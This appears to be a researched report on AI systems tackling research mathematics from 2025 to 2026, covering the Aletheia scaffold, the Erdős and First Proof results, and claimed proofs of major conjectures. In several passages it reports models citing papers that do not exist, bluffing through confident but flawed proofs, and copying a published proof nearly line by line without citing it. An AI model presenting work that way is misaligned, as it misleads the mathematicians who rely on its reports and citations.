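Aletheia adds a scaffold to Deep Think, much like the one Huang and Yang used on the Olympiad problems. A generator drafts a proof, a verifier checks it and a reviser revises it, each by calling a Gemini model. The loop repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

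Separating the verifier from the generator helps because a model can often detect a flaw in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards models for bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia can also stop without giving an answer, which matters to mathematicians with limited time to check proofs. It answered fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, but more than 82% of its answers were correct.

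The other addition was web search. Without it, the model often cited papers that don't exist. Once trained to use search, it mostly cited real papers, but sometimes for theorems they don't contain. These errors are harder to catch because the reader has to open the paper.

### The eigenweights paper

Feng, Yun and Zhang didn't know how to calculate all the eigenweights. After the gold-medal model succeeded with one family of them, the team asked Aletheia for a general method. Aletheia solved the problem for one family of symmetry groups, and then for two more when asked. It used algebraic combinatorics, whose techniques were unfamiliar to the three mathematicians.

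Aletheia supplied all the mathematics in the resulting paper, and Feng wrote it up. The proofs were autonomous by the definition used here, since no one gave a mathematical idea after stating the questions. But an expert chose those questions after seeing a model succeed on a closely related case. The DeepMind team rated the paper publishable but not a major advance.

This goes beyond proving a known lemma, since nobody knew the answer. However, the question came from one recent project, so it wasn't a recognised open problem that many people had tried to solve.

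DeepMind also tested how much of the success came from Aletheia's scaffold by giving the same questions to Deep Think, running on the same newer Gemini model but without the scaffold. Deep Think used a similar amount of computation across the research questions as a whole but failed on all three eigenweight questions. Of 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computation. The contest system could therefore solve many of the problems, but the hardest result depended on the new scaffold.

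### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The DeepMind team's study of Erdős problems is especially valuable because it includes the failures that success stories leave out. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Mathematicians examined the 212 answers that passed Aletheia's verifier. The table divides the 700 problems by outcome.

| Outcome | Problems |
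|---|---|
| No answer that passed the verifier | 488 |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 |
| Correct answer to an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct, but a solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had approved them all. Another quarter solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often an easy one. Only 13, or 6.5%, solved the intended problem.

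Checking whether these solutions were new took the most work. The team at one point counted nine as new, but the number fell to four as people found earlier solutions. In all, nine of the problems already had a solution. Aletheia had located five of those solutions in the literature. For the other four problems it seems to have found its own proof, though the idea may have come from its training data, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

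Two of the four new results solved only part of a problem. A third, on Problem 652, followed immediately from published theorems. The most interesting result, on Problem 1051, was about whether certain rapidly converging series have irrational sums. Mathematicians later generalised that solution with help from Deep Think, and the general version became a research paper. The team's experts thought none of the four results was worth a paper by itself.

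Five mathematicians could not even agree on whether the first proof for Problem 1051 was correct. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. The team therefore used a proof from another run.

Aletheia autonomously solved recognised open problems, but only a few obscure ones. The team thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the four, except possibly Problem 1051. Four in 700 is also a low yield, although a person couldn't have attempted all 700 in a week.

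### First Proof

To test AI's research ability more fairly, eleven mathematicians released ten questions in February 2026 from their own research that they had answered but not published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Most of the questions were lemmas with proofs of no more than five pages. Anyone could try them for about a week before the mathematicians released their solutions.

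The organisers had first tried public models, which wrote confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems. Only the proofs for Problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American, and a nearly identical proof for Problem 9 already existed. A sketch of the proof for Problem 1 was also online, but the models couldn't fill in its gaps. Daniel Litt had forecast that AI would solve two or three of the ten.

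OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed the proof for Problem 2, but withdrew that judgment after outside mathematicians examined it. The model solved Problems 9 and 10 first and others as training continued.

OpenAI's model had some human help. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. Picking out a promising strategy is part of a mathematician's job, so these five proofs are weaker evidence of research-level ability than five unaided proofs would be.

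Aletheia received only the problem statements. DeepMind ran it twice, with different versions of Gemini, and both runs produced answers to the same six problems. On the other four, Aletheia returned nothing, which was more useful than a wrong proof. A majority of the experts consulted accepted nine of the 12 answers, including at least one for each of the six problems, though the experts split five to two on Problem 8.

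The most impressive result was on Problem 7, which a book had listed as open in 2023 and which one of the First Proof organisers had since solved with two colleagues. DeepMind's team thought Aletheia's proof would have merited publication if the human one hadn't come first. Aletheia needed about ten times as much computation for this problem as it had ever used for one before.

Together, Aletheia and OpenAI's model solved eight of the ten problems. Public efforts solved three, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The February results show that seven months after the gold, AI could prove a good share of short research lemmas, but mostly with systems the public couldn't use.

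### Later rounds

The organisers tightened the rules for the next round, in June 2026. They ran the tests themselves, used only public models, and had two or three experts referee each anonymous solution. They counted a proof as correct if it needed at most minor revisions. The October round used a similar procedure.

| Round | Longest human proof | Best single public model | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
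| February 2026 | 5 pages | GPT-5.2 Pro, 2 of 10 | Aletheia, 6 of 10 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 5 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | GPT-6 Astra, 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 |

ProofCouncil is an academic scaffold that combines models from several companies. The June scores depend on a few borderline judgments, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported them as ranges of four to five and six to seven. The problems changed each time, so the table isn't an exact measure of progress. But the limit on proof length rose in each round, and the June organisers discarded two candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from published results.

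*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) found that systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that he had solved after working on it intermittently for about four years. He expected that a good graduate student could solve the variant fairly quickly by adapting his solution, but might need years without it. Three systems solved the variant, all by adapting his proof. Two of them didn't cite his paper, and one borrowed from it almost line by line.

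One system impressed the referees with its approach to a problem about randomly driven equations. It solved the problem by a different route from the human proof, which had taken four or five weeks. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work. The referees often complained that the proofs explained routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones.

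First Proof (2026) reported that by October at least one system had solved each of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra's answers cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

All three rounds tested only whether AI could prove stated results. The organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving results, but had no concrete proposal for measuring that ability.

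Other benchmarks also show a large gap between answering hard questions and solving open ones. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems with known answers, the best score rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 40% in December 2025. But Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of 68 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and that four other models solved none. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean on a budget of $300 per problem.

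## When did AI solve major open problems, and had the gold foretold it?

In May 2026, ten months after the Olympiad gold, AI first solved a famous open problem without human ideas. Bigger results followed that summer and autumn. In November, a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

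Erdős did better by shrinking a grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking a large grid until the distance √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs at distance 1 instead of 2*n*. Some numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, and the best choice for each *n* gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible, so that the exponent must approach 1.

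An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. The model found arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many *n* and a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows without limit as *n* increases, at a rate the conjecture had ruled out.

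The idea came from algebraic number theory. Points on Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in several ways because of how it factorises in the Gaussian integers. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems whose richer symmetries create many more unit distances. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well, but their use on points in a plane was surprising.

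OpenAI tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems that its staff had chosen, including this one. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies, or target this problem. The result therefore counts as autonomous. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

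Liu reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and explained it in a companion paper. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, called the result a milestone. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, thought everyone in combinatorial geometry had tried the problem.

OpenAI chose who saw the result early, and it included critics. Thomas Bloom, who had called the company's October 2025 claim a misrepresentation, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Daniel Litt described the proof as the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

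### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. The conjecture is about polynomial rules that turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how a rule stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the rule is reversible nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole rule is reversible.

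For example, the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1, and subtracting *y*² reverses it. Fable's counterexample is a rule of degree 7 on three numbers. Its determinant is constant, but it sends at least two different inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the rule leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

A person can check the counterexample just by calculating the determinant and substituting the inputs that give the same output. Others verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

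How much humans contributed is less clear. Alberto, who writes an AI newsletter, says Fable worked alone, but Alpöge announced the result in a social-media post, which is weak evidence that he gave no hints. Terence Tao studied the example and thought it highly unlikely that Fable had found it by brute force.

The conjecture's fame also exaggerates the result's importance. As Liu notes, experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

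### Perfect Olympiad scores came afterwards

The first perfect AI scores under official IMO judging came in July 2026, two months after the unit-distance result. AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks for their models. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention during the test. After the students had taken the exam, companies received the problems and had to submit answers within a time limit. Seven of the 666 students also had perfect scores.

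AI overturned a central conjecture in geometry before any system had officially earned a perfect score at the Olympiad, so research success did not require one. That order is odd if contests and research are stages of a single progression. It doesn't prove that they are separate, because different companies built the systems and OpenAI's May model might well have scored 42 too. It had no chance to show this because no Olympiad took place between July 2025 and July 2026.

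The two tests also require different strengths. The unit-distance proof used advanced number theory that few geometers would think to try, which favors a model with very broad knowledge. Such knowledge helped much less on Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, so a model could outperform every expert on the unit-distance problem and still do worse than a good student on Problem 6.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

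On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten open problems. All ten came with Lean proofs, though researchers in the field said some key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu groups the manuscripts into 372 families of results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that most of the results came from a single prompt. People therefore did little beyond choosing the problems and deciding what to publish. OpenAI listed itself as the only author.

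One manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another shows that any set in four-dimensional space that contains a line segment in every direction must have full dimension. The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that efficient algorithms cannot find even slightly better approximations for many optimisation problems.

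About half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. Within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that is a minimum, since few people can have read most of the manuscripts by then. Liu, who helped build the proof-checking system OSVerify, also reports that it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Some of these mistakes may be easy to repair, but manuscripts without a Lean proof still need checking before anyone relies on them.

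Even if only half of the 372 families survived, nearly 200 would remain. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Aletheia found four apparently new solutions among 700 Erdős problems. The two sets of problems differ too much to compare success rates exactly, but such a large change in ten months is hard to explain by easier problems alone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Two results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came in the same autumn. In September OpenAI used a large swarm of AI agents to prove that the equations can break down under an outside force, and the announcement set off a dispute over credit that *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without one. Tao (2026) noted the release that day in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes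 singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known set, has real part ½. It matters because it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than √*x*.

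The proof descends from Stepanov's method for a simpler version of the problem, which involves counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system:

1. Build a polynomial that vanishes *m* times over at every solution.
2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats.
3. There are therefore at most *d*/*m* solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times over. Alpöge had ideas for imitating this in a toy case and steered Claude towards a fuller setting. Claude then suggested a chain of about √*X* "theta lifts" for primes up to *X*. These operations turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him towards the end, in areas of mathematics he had not mastered.

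The proof was therefore not autonomous. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observed that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding the model. It is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of the model's ability alone.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note, with no readable proof. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), four checks had confirmed the result:

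- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

This establishes that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Experts could not understand the outline in Alpöge's note. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length.

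People also began writing versions in ordinary mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, but it depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved.

### What the later systems share with the gold-medal models

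Google DeepMind has documented the closest link between the contest and research, since it built Aletheia from the model that won gold, but none of the four results above came from DeepMind.

OpenAI described both its 2025 Olympiad model and its unit-distance model as general-purpose reasoning models, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Hsu credited test-time compute for much of the Olympiad result. After verifying the unit-distance proof, OpenAI also measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

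The company did not disclose in that announcement how it had trained the new model, or whether it had reused the Olympiad team's method of grading proofs. It is also unclear how many people worked on both models. Noam Brown, who discussed the Olympiad work in 2025, also spoke publicly about the August results, but the papers list no names. It is plausible that the new model built directly on the Olympiad model, but this is unconfirmed.

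Anthropic did not announce a gold-level score in July 2025, yet its models produced the Jacobian counterexample and most of the Riemann proof. A company therefore did not need to announce a gold for its models to solve major problems. The gold scores were one sign of a broader improvement in reasoning models.

Later projects also had resources that the prose-writing Olympiad systems lacked. OpenAI's September result used many agents and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. The Riemann proof also took months of direction by an expert, and Lean made it possible to trust an argument far too long for anyone to referee. The unit-distance result needed none of these, which makes it the best evidence that the approach behind OpenAI's gold could extend to research with a stronger model.

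### How the forecasts fared

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, had disagreed for years over whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. In 2021 they each estimated the probability that an AI would reach IMO gold by 2025 under the contest's time limits. Christiano recorded the terms in the forum post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), which put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

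Yudkowsky gave the gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which is a modest shift. AI reached gold-medal level sooner than Christiano expected, but that can't show whether contest skill leads to research ability, because neither man was forecasting that.

Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu made a bet that directly concerns research ability. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms in March 2025. The bet is on whether, by March 2030, AI will be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt will be the judge.

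Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those 3:1 odds, Litt would profit on average only if the chance of such papers was below 25%.

In February 2026, well before the deadline, Litt said he expected to lose his bet and thought he had misjudged even the models that already existed, according to a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. He conceded in August, after OpenAI's ten results. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he expected one very soon, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

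Cost was no longer much of an obstacle. Alberto quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public model's prices. That figure covers only the successes, and Brown said OpenAI had also tried and failed to solve other major problems.

Litt told Be Giant that, besides getting the timing wrong, he had wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Models were instead doing excellent work in a "fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lacked many human skills, but their superhuman abilities in other areas could make up for some of these gaps. This also explains how models could be so uneven at contests and still succeed in research.

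In July 2025, Litt said only that the gold did not bring a proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly into view. That was a reasonable judgment at the time, although a proof followed 16 months later. The proof came from another company's model, working with an expert who had wanted to solve the problem since childhood.

The people who built OpenAI's gold-medal model were also too cautious. Alexander Wei's trend was right about the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. The unit-distance proof came about a year ahead of the trend, on a problem that had surely taken mathematicians far more than 1,500 hours in total. The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which Wei had thought were very far away.

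### What AI still does less well

By September 2026, few leading mathematicians doubted that AI could solve hard problems. In a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields medallists accepted that language models could solve major open problems in many fields. They objected to how AI companies were using that ability.

Litt argued in a September interview, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), that models can work through calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but struggle with intuition, building theory and identifying the right questions. The record above fits this description. People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, and the unit-distance proof combined existing tools.

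A solution can also be less useful than the work it replaces, because mathematicians value a famous problem partly for the methods they develop while trying to solve it. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

Explanation is the most visible weakness. Tao ranked the results of 20 November by how well people had digested them. A related result on fluids without friction came first because it had a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof was readable but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last, and Tao expected it to take some time to understand, but he noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.
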